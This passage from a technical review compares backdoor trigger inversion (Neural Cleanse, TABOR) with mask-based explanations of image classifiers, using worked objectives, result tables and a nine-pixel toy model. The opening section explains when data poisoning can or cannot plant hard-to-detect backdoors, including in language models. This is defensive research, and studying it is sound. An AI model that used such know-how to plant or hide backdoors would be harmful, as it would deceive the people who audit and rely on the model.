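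Both results prove that some backdoors are undetectable, but they don't show that an ordinary poisoned model is. To plant an undetectable backdoor of the kind they describe, the attacker has to modify the model directly or control the randomness. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that stamping images and changing their labels can't give the attacker the same protection.

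Let $V$ be the rule that decides whether an input contains a trigger. In Kaneko's setting, the only information the training procedure gets about $V$ is the labels of the poisoned data. If the backdoor works, the trained model responds to new triggers but not to other inputs, so training has learned $V$ from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn $V$ too. If $V$ is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, poisoning can't plant a backdoor that relies on it.

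Kaneko tested this on language models with two secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position. The attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides' models stayed at chance, about 50 per cent. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

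The theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers. A defender with only clean images has none. Kaneko tried to produce such examples with PICCOLO, generating inputs from its candidate phrases and labelling them with the backdoored model's responses. When the trigger consisted of one or two required strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings it usually took more examples, and with ten it failed in most runs.

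## How to explain one prediction by learning a mask

Unlike trigger inversion, which searches for one change that works on many images, a mask explanation concerns one prediction for a single image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), whose method many later ones build on, treat an explanation as a rule about how the model responds when the image changes, so anyone can test it by making the change and rerunning the model.

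### Deletion masks and preservation masks

The user picks an image $x$, a class $c$ (usually the one the model predicted) and one of three fills: a constant colour, random noise or blur. For a constant colour or noise, the altered image $x'$ follows the stamping formula, with the fill in place of the trigger's pattern. For blur, the mask value sets the blur's standard deviation at each pixel, from no blur at 0 to 10 pixels at 1. A value of 0.5 therefore gives a moderately blurred pixel, not an equal mix of the sharp and most blurred versions.

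To find a deletion mask, the search minimises

$$\min_m\; \lambda\,|m| + f_c(x')$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. The search replaces as little of the image as possible while pushing this probability down. For a preservation mask, it minimises

$$\min_m\; \lambda\,|1-m| - f_c(x')$$

Here $|1-m|$ measures how much of the image stays, so the search keeps as little as possible while holding the probability up.

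A deletion mask shows evidence whose removal changes the prediction, and a preservation mask shows evidence that is enough to sustain it. The two can differ when an image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either dog's face is enough to sustain the prediction "dog". A deletion mask then has to cover both faces. A preservation mask could show just one, and it would not show that the other is also enough.

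### Masks that act as adversarial patterns

A search for a deletion mask can produce an adversarial pattern because any mask that lowers the probability improves the objective, even if it doesn't hide the object.

Fong and Vedaldi give two examples of artefacts with GoogLeNet, an image classifier. In the first, the model initially recognised a cup with high confidence. The search used all three fills together and left the cup visible, but it added fine swirls along the rim that stopped the model from recognising it. In the second, the search used a constant colour and added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky instead of removing a pole. Constant colours and noise cause more of these artefacts than blur does because they create sharp contrasts.

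To avoid them, Fong and Vedaldi change the deletion objective to

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1 |m| + \lambda_2 \sum_u |\nabla m(u)|^3 + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(x'_\tau)\big]$$

where $\nabla m(u)$ is the difference between neighbouring mask values at position $u$, and $x'_\tau$ is the altered image after a random shift of $\tau$ pixels. This objective and the way they build the mask include three remedies:

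- **Random jitter.** The search shifts the image by 0 to 3 pixels relative to the mask and averages the probability over the shifts. This rules out patterns that work only in exact alignment with the image, as the swirls on the rim probably did.
- **Total variation.** The middle term cubes the differences between neighbouring mask values, so a single jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, while ten steps of 0.1 cost only 0.01 in total. Besides scattered dots, this discourages thin lines and sharp borders.
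- **A low-resolution mask.** The search sets only 28 × 28 values, then enlarges the mask eightfold and smooths it. Total variation makes fine detail costly, but a coarse mask cannot contain it at all.

The standard settings are $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and 300 steps of gradient descent, with blur as the fill. The search starts by blurring a circle in the middle of the image, just large enough to have 99 per cent of the effect of blurring everything. With this $\lambda_1$, blurring adds at most 0.0001 to the objective for each of the 784 mask values. Ignoring total variation, blurring another 100 of them, about an eighth of the image, therefore reduces the objective if it lowers the probability by more than one percentage point.

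The mask that left the pole intact came from a search with these same two weights, so the penalties alone don't seem to prevent artefacts when the fill is a constant colour.

### What the deletion masks showed

A mask describes a change to the image, so Fong and Vedaldi could compare it with other explanations by blurring the regions each one highlighted. For a photograph of a truck, another attribution method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply. They also checked the surprising mask for chocolate sauce by hand. Blurring the spoon did lower the score more than blurring the jar of sauce, and the training images for this class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

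They then tested whether the masks depended on fine detail. They smoothed each mask further, turned it into a cut-out with only the values 0 and 1, and applied the cut-outs to 5,000 ImageNet images with each of the three fills. The class probability fell quickly with all three fills, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence against artefacts, since an adversarial pattern tuned to blur would be unlikely to work after the mask was simplified and the fill was changed.

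Fong and Vedaldi compared their method with others by finding the smallest box around each highlighted region that, when blurred, removed 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the class probability. Their method gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. They also compared how strongly the masks covered eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes. The masks covered eyes more strongly in every class, with a large difference for tigers and a small one for bison.

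The masks were less good at locating whole objects. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the strongest point of its map lies on the object. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the masks scored 37 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for always pointing at the centre and 51 per cent for the best method. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well, because the smallest region that decides a prediction is often not the whole object. Their method also had trouble with very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on the mask.

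Masks for adversarial examples looked different from masks for ordinary images. A small classifier trained on the masks alone told the two apart with 93.6 per cent accuracy. Applying the masks to 5,000 adversarial images restored the model's original prediction for 41 per cent of them. A mask can therefore help show that somebody has manipulated an input, at least for the one type of attack tested.

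### Fixing the area instead of weighting it

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are still hard to choose, because the objective adds a probability, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Fong and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with extremal perturbations, for which the user fixes the area and the method searches only for the best mask of that size.

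Their method mainly looks for preservation masks, so it is easier to describe with a mask $k$ in which 1 means that a pixel stays. Let $x_k$ be the image with everything outside the mask blurred, and $N$ the number of pixels. For an area $a$, given as a share of the image, the search looks for

$$k_a = \underset{|k| = aN}{\text{argmax}}\; f_c(x_k)$$

Here $f_c$ is the class score before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The search runs once for each of several areas and then picks the smallest one that reaches a required score $f_0$:

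$$a^* = \min\{a : f_c(x_{k_a}) \ge f_0\}$$

Fong and colleagues tried masks that keep 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the image, and set $f_0$ to the score of the whole image. If the 10 per cent mask for a photograph scores below $f_0$ and the 20 per cent mask reaches it, the method returns the 20 per cent mask.

By definition, no smaller mask reaches the required score, so we learn about all the smaller masks from this one. In practice, this is true only if gradient descent finds the best mask for each area, which it may not. The true minimum in the example could also lie anywhere between 10 and 20 per cent, because only these six areas were tried.

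To keep the area fixed during gradient descent, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from smallest to largest and compare them with the sorted values of a perfect mask. For an area of 40 per cent and five pixels, those values are (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. A mask with the values (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) after sorting, so its penalty is 0.10. A mask with 0.4 at every pixel has the same mask norm of 2, but its penalty is 1.20. The penalty pushes the mask towards the right area and towards values of 0 and 1, but doesn't dictate which pixels to keep.

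This penalty also has a weight, but it doesn't need careful tuning. The weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the 1,600 steps, so the mask ends up with almost exactly the required area whatever the weight's precise value. This method needs more computation than the original, taking 9,600 steps for six areas instead of 300.

The method also builds smoothness into the mask instead of penalising roughness. An ordinary blur would smooth a coarse mask but lower its peaks, so a pixel that should stay completely would end up partly blurred. Fong and colleagues replace the average in the blur with a maximum:

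$$k(u) = \max_v\; g(u - v)\,\bar{k}(v)$$

Here $\bar{k}$ is the coarse mask, and $g$ is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off smoothly. The final mask is also 1 wherever the coarse mask is 1, and it cannot change faster than the bump does. The search uses a softened maximum because an exact one would pass gradients to very few mask values.

In one of their examples, keeping about 15 per cent of the image gave a higher score than the whole image. Hiding the best 20 per cent lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. They also checked whether a larger mask always scored at least as high as a smaller one, up to the area $a^*$, and found that it did for 98.45 per cent of the ImageNet validation images. When they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, the masks changed substantially, as expected if the masks depend on what the model has learned.

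The table gives the percentage of hits in the pointing game for the networks VGG16 and ResNet50 on COCO and on VOC, another collection of photographs with labelled objects. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the score it produces.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
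| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Plain gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations were competitive, but Grad-CAM was better in three of the four columns and needs only one backward pass through the network. The kept pixels in a single extremal perturbation mask all have about the same value, so the mask has no strongest point to use in the game. Fong and colleagues had to add up masks of four sizes and smooth the result, so the game doesn't test a single mask.

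The same search can select feature maps inside the network, with one mask value per map. In a GoogLeNet example, 25 of the 528 feature maps in one layer were enough to reach the original score.

### What to put in place of the removed pixels

All these masks depend on the fill, and researchers disagree about which one to use. Classifiers learn from natural photographs, so their response to a grey or blurred patch may have little to do with what the patch hides. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a model that recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391, but greying out patches of the background while the car stayed in view lowered it to 0.003. In a larger test with randomly greyed-out segments, the model assigned about a fifth of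 the altered images to three classes, including "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze".

Blur, by contrast, can leave too much behind. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the gaps in four ways, and counted how often a classifier still gave the right species. With the original photographs, the classifier was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

| Fill in place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
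|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Plausible background painted by a neural network | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Noise has the lowest figure, but it isn't necessarily the best fill, because it may confuse the model as well as hide the bird. With blur, even a deletion mask that covers the whole image fails to destroy the prediction for some photographs. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs, the model still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000 classes.

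Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed filling the gap with content that could plausibly have been there. They want to know the model's average prediction over everything the hidden region might have contained, given the visible part of the image:

$$p(c \mid x_{\text{visible}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p(\hat{x} \mid x_{\text{visible}})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\text{visible}}, \hat{x})\,\big]$$

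The distribution of possible contents $\hat{x}$ is unknown, so the FIDO method approximates it with a generator, a neural network trained to complete images. The generator's input must specify exactly which pixels are missing, so the mask can't partly replace a pixel. FIDO therefore gives every pixel a probability of staying, draws a batch of masks containing only zeros and ones, fills the gaps with the generator, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. This takes about a minute per image.

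They compared six fills for preservation masks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the mask fails to match the box people drew around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped each image to the box around the mask, enlarged the crop and classified it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's area (as a share of the image, raised to 5 per cent if smaller) minus the logarithm of the class probability, so it is lowest for small boxes whose contents the model still recognises. Lower is better in both columns.

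| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Weaker generator (VAE) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Stronger generator (CA-GAN) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The stronger generator has by far the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues reasonably reply that a small mask need not fill a box drawn around the whole object. But a centred box covering half of every image had a localisation error of 46.9 per cent and a saliency metric of 0.414, better than all but one of the fills on each measure. The localisation error also depends heavily on how one draws the box. When Agarwal and Nguyen tested FIDO on 2,000 correctly classified images and chose the best cut-off for the mask, its error was only 27.9 per cent.

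The two groups disagree about which kind of mask suits a generator. Chang and colleagues found more artefacts in deletion masks than in preservation masks, especially with a simple fill. They suspect deletion is too easy, because the search can lower the score of one class by raising any of the other 999, as an adversarial example does. A preservation mask has to support one specific class, which is harder to do by accident.

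Agarwal and Nguyen object that a preservation mask may leave only the object, so the generator must fill in an entire background, which it never learned to do. It learned to fill a hole using the surroundings. When they tried preservation masks on photographs of birds, the generator put feathers and beaks in the background. With deletion masks, it replaced the bird with convincing scenery.

Their own method therefore uses deletion. It starts with no replaced pixels, adds the two mask positions with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability reaches chance level. It needs no weights, jitter or fixed number of steps. With blur as the fill, this simpler search had a localisation error of 24.4 per cent, compared with 29.35 per cent for Fong and Vedaldi's original method. Adding the generator lowered the error only to 24.03 per cent. The generator helped more on another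 test, which measures how quickly blacking out the highest-ranked pixels lowers the class probability. The simpler search improved that score from 0.165 to 0.153, and adding the generator improved it to 0.131.

These results favour deletion with a generator, but they aren't conclusive, because FIDO also searches differently. Chang and colleagues' objection may also matter less with a good generator, which gives the search less freedom to create adversarial patterns.

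A generator can cause a different error by restoring what the mask removes. If a mask hides a bird's head, a good generator may paint a similar head from the visible body. The prediction then stays the same, so the head seems unimportant. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) makes this argument and concludes that explanations using simple fills mark too many pixels as important, while those using generators may mark too few. It proposes filling the masked area with knockoffs, a tool from statistics. Knockoffs are substitute values that follow the same distribution as the real ones but are as unrelated as possible to the values they replace. The paper tests them only on MNIST digits, where the knockoffs often looked like a typical example of the digit or like a different digit.

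MNIST also shows that the best fill depends on the data. The average colour of the images is a dark grey, and replacing the black background with it would make the whole background seem important. Popescu and colleagues used black as their simple fill instead, but replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so including the background in a deletion mask has no effect on the prediction.

### How researchers regard mask explanations now

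In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sarpong and Commey treat the fill as part of what an explanation means. A mask based on blur shows how the prediction changes when a region is blurred, while a mask based on a generator shows how it changes when the region contains something else plausible. If two explanations that use different fills disagree, the cause may be the fills and not the model. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs along with the picture. They prefer generators as a way to avoid unnatural images, but note that a generator is a second model that also needs checking.

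The same objective applies when a second network produces the masks directly. In *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019) trained such a network to keep its masks as small as possible while preserving the original model's accuracy.

Sarpong and Commey also compare methods by their formal properties. Fong and Vedaldi's masks depend only on the function the model computes, not on how its layers are arranged. However, the mask values don't add up to the prediction, so a value of 0.8 doesn't mean a pixel contributed 80 per cent of the prediction.

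Researchers still develop the method. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present SEAMS, which finds preservation masks for recent networks, including vision transformers. It avoids both fixed areas and sorting by making the pixels compete for a budget $\alpha$. The search adjusts a positive number $u$ for each pixel, and the mask is

$$k = \text{clip}\Big(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\text{mean}(u)},\; 0,\; 1\Big)$$

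where "clip" cuts off values above 1. With four pixels, $u = (6, 1, 0.5, 0.5)$ and a budget of 0.25, the mask is about (0.75, 0.13, 0.06, 0.06). Raising the first number to 14 changes it to about (0.88, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03), so a gain for one pixel lowers all the others. The search also adjusts the budget itself, which starts at 0.25 and carries a penalty.

SEAMS minimises the squared difference between the model's output for the altered image and its output for the original. A mask that raises the score above its original value therefore counts as an error, whereas in extremal perturbations it counts as an improvement. SEAMS also extends jitter by randomly cropping, rotating and recolouring the altered image during the search.

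Trędowicz and colleagues use a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the image and a strongly distorted one as the fill. The blurred copy keeps the rough layout, and the distorted copy makes the search less likely to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring. This needs no generator, but the mixture doesn't look like a natural photograph, so the objection to unnatural images still applies. They describe a SEAMS mask as sufficient within this particular mixture, which is more cautious than calling it sufficient in general.

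They also found that different networks often rely on different regions of the same image, even when the masks preserve the output equally well. Chang and colleagues had seen this in older networks. For one bird photo, AlexNet relied more on the body, while VGG and ResNet relied more on the head.

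## How the two optimisation problems correspond and where they differ

A deletion mask and a recovered trigger both replace part of an image to change the model's output. Three changes turn the deletion-mask objective into the Neural Cleanse objective. The steps below are a reconstruction, since neither Fong and Vedaldi nor Wang and colleagues derive one objective from the other.

### From a deletion mask to a trigger

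In the common notation, a mask value of 1 means that the fill replaces the pixel. If $x$ is the image and $r$ the fill, the altered image is $(1-m)x + mr$. A deletion mask for an image that the model assigns to class $c$ solves

$$\min_m\; \lambda|m| + f_c\big((1-m)x + mr\big)$$

This leaves out jitter, total variation and the blur fill, which does not follow this formula.

Start with the number of images. Let $X$ be a set of clean images and $c(x)$ the class that the model gives to $x$. A single mask for all of them solves

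$$\min_m\; \lambda|m| + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} f_{c(x)}\big((1-m)x + mr\big)$$

A mask shared by all images can no longer move with an object from one photograph to the next. It marks the region that, when covered by the fill in every image, changes the most predictions. If photographers tend to centre their subjects, that region will be the middle of the image.

Next, change the output that the search is after. Instead of making each image lose its own class, require all of them to reach one class $t$, and take $X$ from the other classes:

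$$\min_m\; \lambda|m| + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} -\log f_t\big((1-m)x + mr\big)$$

With two classes, moving an input out of one class puts it in the other. With ten digits, a grey patch might turn one 7 into a 1 and another into a 9, which counts as a success for the old objective but not for the new one. The logarithm turns the probability into the cross-entropy that Neural Cleanse uses, and this helps the search get started. When the model gives class $t$ a probability of 0.001, a small increase in the score for $t$ (before the model converts scores into probabilities) lowers the cross-entropy about 1,000 times as much as it raises the probability.

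With a fixed fill, this version often has no useful solution, since covering parts of a 7 with grey will rarely produce a 4. A white fill would work on the digit model with the white square, but the defender does not know the trigger's colour. The last change is therefore to replace the fixed fill $r$ with a pattern $\Delta$ that the search adjusts together with the mask:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \lambda|m| + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} -\log f_t\big((1-m)x + m\Delta\big)$$

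This is the Neural Cleanse objective. The main remaining difference is that Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ to reach a required success rate, while Fong and Vedaldi leave it fixed.

The effect of masking a pixel depends on the value that replaces it. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, so replacing pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$ changes the score by $w_i(r_i - x_i)$. Suppose a backdoor gives a corner pixel a weight of 5, and that pixel is black ($x_i = 0$) in every clean image. If the fill is also black, the score doesn't change, so including the corner in a deletion mask does not help. A learned pattern can turn the pixel white ($r_i = 1$) and raise the score by 5.

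For a linear classifier, the plain gradient consists of the weights, so it would reveal the weight immediately. Fong and Vedaldi reject this gradient as an explanation of a single image because it is the same for every image. Someone looking for a backdoor, however, wants a property of the model that does not depend on the image.

### The same objective as a preservation mask

One can also reach Neural Cleanse from the preservation mask. Write $k = 1 - m$ for the part of the image that stays. A preservation mask for class $t$ then solves

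$$\min_k\; \lambda|k| - f_t\big(kx + (1-k)r\big)$$

Now let the search invent the image it explains, calling that image $\Delta$, and use each clean image in turn as the fill:

$$\min_{k,\Delta}\; \lambda|k| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{r \in X} f_t\big(k\Delta + (1-k)r\big)$$

Except for the cross-entropy, this objective is the same as Neural Cleanse's, with $k$ as the trigger's mask. A recovered trigger is therefore the smallest part of an invented image that is enough to make the classifier predict class $t$, whichever clean image surrounds it. The trigger is both a small change to the clean image that alters the prediction and a small region of the stamped image that sustains the new prediction.

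This also suggests that, when explaining a suspicious image, the parts the mask removes should be filled with clean images. If the image carries a trigger, a preservation search with this fill solves the Neural Cleanse problem with the pattern already known.

### Methods between the two

Optimising over a single image, with the chosen class and the free fill kept, could produce a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that shows what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that both can come from the same optimisation problem, which balances the distance from the original input against the distance from the desired output. Solving this problem does not guarantee that the result explains anything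 to a person.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by taking the fill from a real image. In one example, the model classifies a bird as a Crested Auklet, and the user wants to know why it is not a Red Faced Cormorant. The method takes a distractor, an image that the model already classifies as a cormorant, and copies as little of it as possible, in this case the beak, into the original to change the prediction.

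The copying happens in the features. If $g$ computes the features, $x$ is the original image and $d$ the distractor, the altered features are

$$(1-a)\,g(x) + a\,P\,g(d)$$

This is the stamping formula with a mask $a$ that has one value, 0 or 1, for each cell of the feature grid. The matrix $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells, so that a beak on the left can replace a beak on the right. The search tries every pair of cells, makes the replacement that most raises the probability of the chosen class, and repeats this until the prediction changes. On a 16 × 16 grid, the first step tries 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs. A faster version allows fractional values in $a$ and $P$ and uses gradient descent. On bird photographs, it found the same solution as the exhaustive search in 80 per cent of cases.

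This method resembles a deletion mask because it explains one image, and Neural Cleanse because it aims for a chosen class with a fill that the search partly determines. Goyal and colleagues chose not to optimise the pixels directly because they thought the results would probably not be interpretable. Their restriction limits backdoor detection, because a clean distractor image of the target class does not contain the trigger for the search to copy. If the distractor is stamped with the trigger, copying it should be the quickest way to change the prediction.

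Later work varied the fill and the region. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) uses several distractors. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) fixes the region in advance and uses a generative model, guided by the classifier, to fill it. In security research, *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds terms from mask explanation to the Neural Cleanse objective. Cognitive Distillation applies a mask explanation to each image separately.

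| Method | Images used | Output sought | Fill | Penalty or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion mask | One | Lose the predicted class | Blur, constant or noise | Replaced area, total variation |
| Preservation mask | One | Keep the predicted class | Blur, constant or noise | Kept area |
| Cognitive Distillation | One | Keep the model's output | Random noise | Kept area, total variation |
| Counterfactual Visual Explanations | One and a distractor | Reach a chosen class | Features of the distractor | Number of replaced cells |
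| Region-constrained counterfactuals | One | Change the prediction | Generated content | Region fixed in advance |
| Adversarial patch | Many | Reach a chosen class | Learned pattern | Patch size fixed in advance |
| Neural Cleanse | Many | Reach class $t$ | Learned pattern | Mask norm |
| TABOR | Many | Reach class $t$, also with the trigger alone; return to the true class without it | Learned pattern | Size and smoothness |

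### A model with nine pixels

A toy example invented for this comparison is small enough to check by hand. An image has nine pixels, each on or off. The backdoored model outputs class $t$ if pixel 9 is on or if at least three of pixels 1 to 4 are on, and "other" otherwise. Pixel 9 is the trigger, and pixels 1 to 4 are the features that normally identify $t$. A clean model has only the rule about pixels 1 to 4. Pixel 9 is off in every clean image, and the mask explanations fill removed pixels with "off". The table gives the smallest number of pixels that each search can return.

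| Search | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion for $t$ over all clean "other" images | 1 | 3 |
| Preservation mask, image with pixels 1 to 4 on | 3 | 3 |
| Deletion mask, same image | 2 | 2 |
| Preservation mask, image with pixels 1, 2 and 9 on | 1 | 0 |
| Deletion mask, same image | 1 | None exists |
| Deletion mask, image with pixels 1 and 2 on | None exists | None exists |

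Trigger inversion finds pixel 9 in the backdoored model. In the clean model, it has to turn on three of pixels 1 to 4, because some of the "other" images have none of them on. A defender has only one of the models, so they would have to compare the number of pixels it finds with the 2 pixels the search needs to turn every clean image of class $t$ into "other".

The result also depends on the defender having varied images. If pixels 1 and 2 were on in every "other" image, turning on pixel 3 would be enough in either model, so the clean model would also appear to have a one-pixel trigger.

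For a clean image of class $t$ with pixels 1 to 4 on, keeping three of them preserves the prediction and deleting two changes it, in both models. When the image has pixels 1, 2 and 9 on, the backdoored model outputs $t$ only because of pixel 9, so the preservation mask and the deletion mask both consist of that pixel. The clean model outputs "other" for this image and would do so even if every pixel were off, so its preservation mask is empty and no deletion mask exists.

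The last row concerns a clean image of the other class, the kind of image the defender mostly has. Deleting pixels can only turn them off, so it can never turn on pixel 9. For every clean image in this example, the mask search therefore tests only images with pixel 9 off, and the backdoored and clean models agree on all of those. No mask explanation of these images can distinguish the two models, however good the optimisation is.

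With "on" as the fill, the search could find pixel 9. But for the image with pixels 1 and 2 on, it could just as well return pixel 3 or 4, since turning on any of the three produces $t$. One has to try the same changes on other images to see that only pixel 9 produces $t$ on every image.

### A recovered trigger as a rule

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how the model responds to certain inputs. One of their examples is that rotating an image does not change the output. Such a rule has an error rate, the share of cases in which its prediction is wrong, so one can search for good rules much as one trains a classifier. With $Q$ for the rule, $R(Q)$ for a penalty on complicated rules and $L$ for the error on one image, the search is

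$$\min_Q\; \lambda R(Q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Q, x_i, f)$$

Trigger inversion fits this form, although Fong and Vedaldi do not discuss it. The rule is "the model assigns any image with this patch to class $t$", and the penalty is the mask norm. If $L$ is 1 when the model outputs a class other than $t$ and 0 otherwise, the average error is 1 minus the attack success rate. Neural Cleanse uses cross-entropy instead because the gradient of this 0–1 loss is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it.

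The attack success rate therefore measures how accurate an explanation is. Tao and colleagues' kangaroo trigger was a good rule for the 50 turtle photographs used to find it but a poor one for turtles in general, because it failed on most other turtle photographs.

A small mask also makes the rule more informative. Fong and Vedaldi note that if a model ignores rotations of up to 30 degrees, it also ignores rotations of up to 10, so the best rule uses the largest angle for which it still holds. Similarly, "pixel 9 on gives $t$" implies "pixels 8 and 9 on give $t$", so removing an unnecessary pixel gives a rule that applies to more images, at least for masks of zeros and ones.

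A deletion mask also gives a rule, but only for one image, for instance that the model no longer recognises the truck in a particular photograph when a certain region is blurred. Fong and Vedaldi can test this rule with a different fill or a slightly shifted mask, but not on another photograph, where the truck may be somewhere else. Trigger inversion requires the same change to work on all the images, so it gives a model-wide rule.

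The rule about pixel 9 applies to the whole model but is incomplete. In the toy example, the backdoored model assigns 336 of the 512 possible images to class $t$. The rule covers 256 of these and is always right. It does not cover the other 80, which are the only images of class $t$ that occur without an attacker. One needs the mask explanations to learn how the model recognises $t$ in normal use.

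### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines exact versions of these explanations. An absolute explanation of a class is a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees the classifier predicts that class, whatever values the other pixels take. A counterexample is a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees some other class. A set is minimal if removing any value would lose the guarantee, so two minimal sets can differ in size.

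Every explanation of a class provably conflicts with every counterexample to it, meaning that the two give opposite values to at least one pixel. If they did not conflict, some image would match both, and the model would have to both assign it to the class and not do so. A complete list of the counterexamples is therefore enough to compute all the explanations, and vice versa.

The toy model has five absolute explanations of $t$. One is "pixel 9 on", and the other four each require three of pixels 1 to 4 to be on. The model also has six counterexamples, each consisting of "pixel 9 off" and two of pixels 1 to 4 off. Pixel 9 appears in all six because every counterexample has to conflict with "pixel 9 on".

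The 2019 paper demonstrates the theorem on a small network that distinguishes the digits 5 and 6. To keep the lists short, it allows only black or white pixels and changes only those in a chosen patch. For one image of a 5, the patch has 20 pixels. Setting any one of them to black guarantees the prediction "5", so there are 20 explanations of one pixel each. The only counterexample has to conflict with all 20, so it makes the whole patch white, and the network then classifies the digit as a 6.

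A perfectly reliable trigger contains an absolute explanation of its target class. The theorem then implies, although this is not stated in the paper, that any exact explanation of why a clean image is not a 4 must include at least one pixel of the white square, with a value other than white. An example would be "this is a 7 because of these strokes, and because the corner is not white". Exact explanations of clean images therefore contain evidence of the backdoor that masks with a fixed fill can miss completely.

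Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved a similar theorem for a single input. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the prediction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. For the toy image with pixels 1 to 4 on, any two of the four form a contrastive explanation. A set needs three of them to overlap with every such pair, which is why the preservation mask has three pixels and the deletion mask two. A feature therefore appears in some sufficient reason only if it appears in some contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states.

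In one of the 2020 experiments, this kind of search found something close to a natural trigger. The researchers trained a model to distinguish real MNIST digits from digits produced by a neural network. The network sometimes left a few grey pixels at the edge of its images, and the model had learned to rely on this flaw, so changing a single edge pixel of a real 6 changed the prediction. A deletion mask with a black fill would probably have missed this, since the edges of real MNIST images are normally black already. The finding concerns individual images and does not establish that the same pixel works on every digit.

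### How to recognise a change that works everywhere

A one-pixel change to a single image may or may not be a trigger. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) provide a way to tell in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. They proved that the features altered by a minimal change always belong to some sufficient reason for the new prediction. The other features in that reason, called the support, must stay the same for the new prediction to be certain.

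In the toy image with pixels 1 and 2 on, turning on pixel 3 produces $t$ only as long as those two pixels stay on, so they are the support of that change. Turning on pixel 9 produces $t$ whatever the other pixels are, so the support of that change is empty. In these terms, trigger inversion looks for a small change with an empty support. The 2026 paper gives a three-feature example with the same structure, though it does not mention backdoors.

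Ordinary changes seem very different from triggers in this respect. The paper explains 3,755 predictions of small neural networks on tabular data with 27 features on average. A minimal change altered about 2 features and had a support of about 21. A change that altered 2 features and had no support would stand out. But these networks had at most 1,121 trainable parameters, and nobody has computed exact supports for an image classifier of realistic size.

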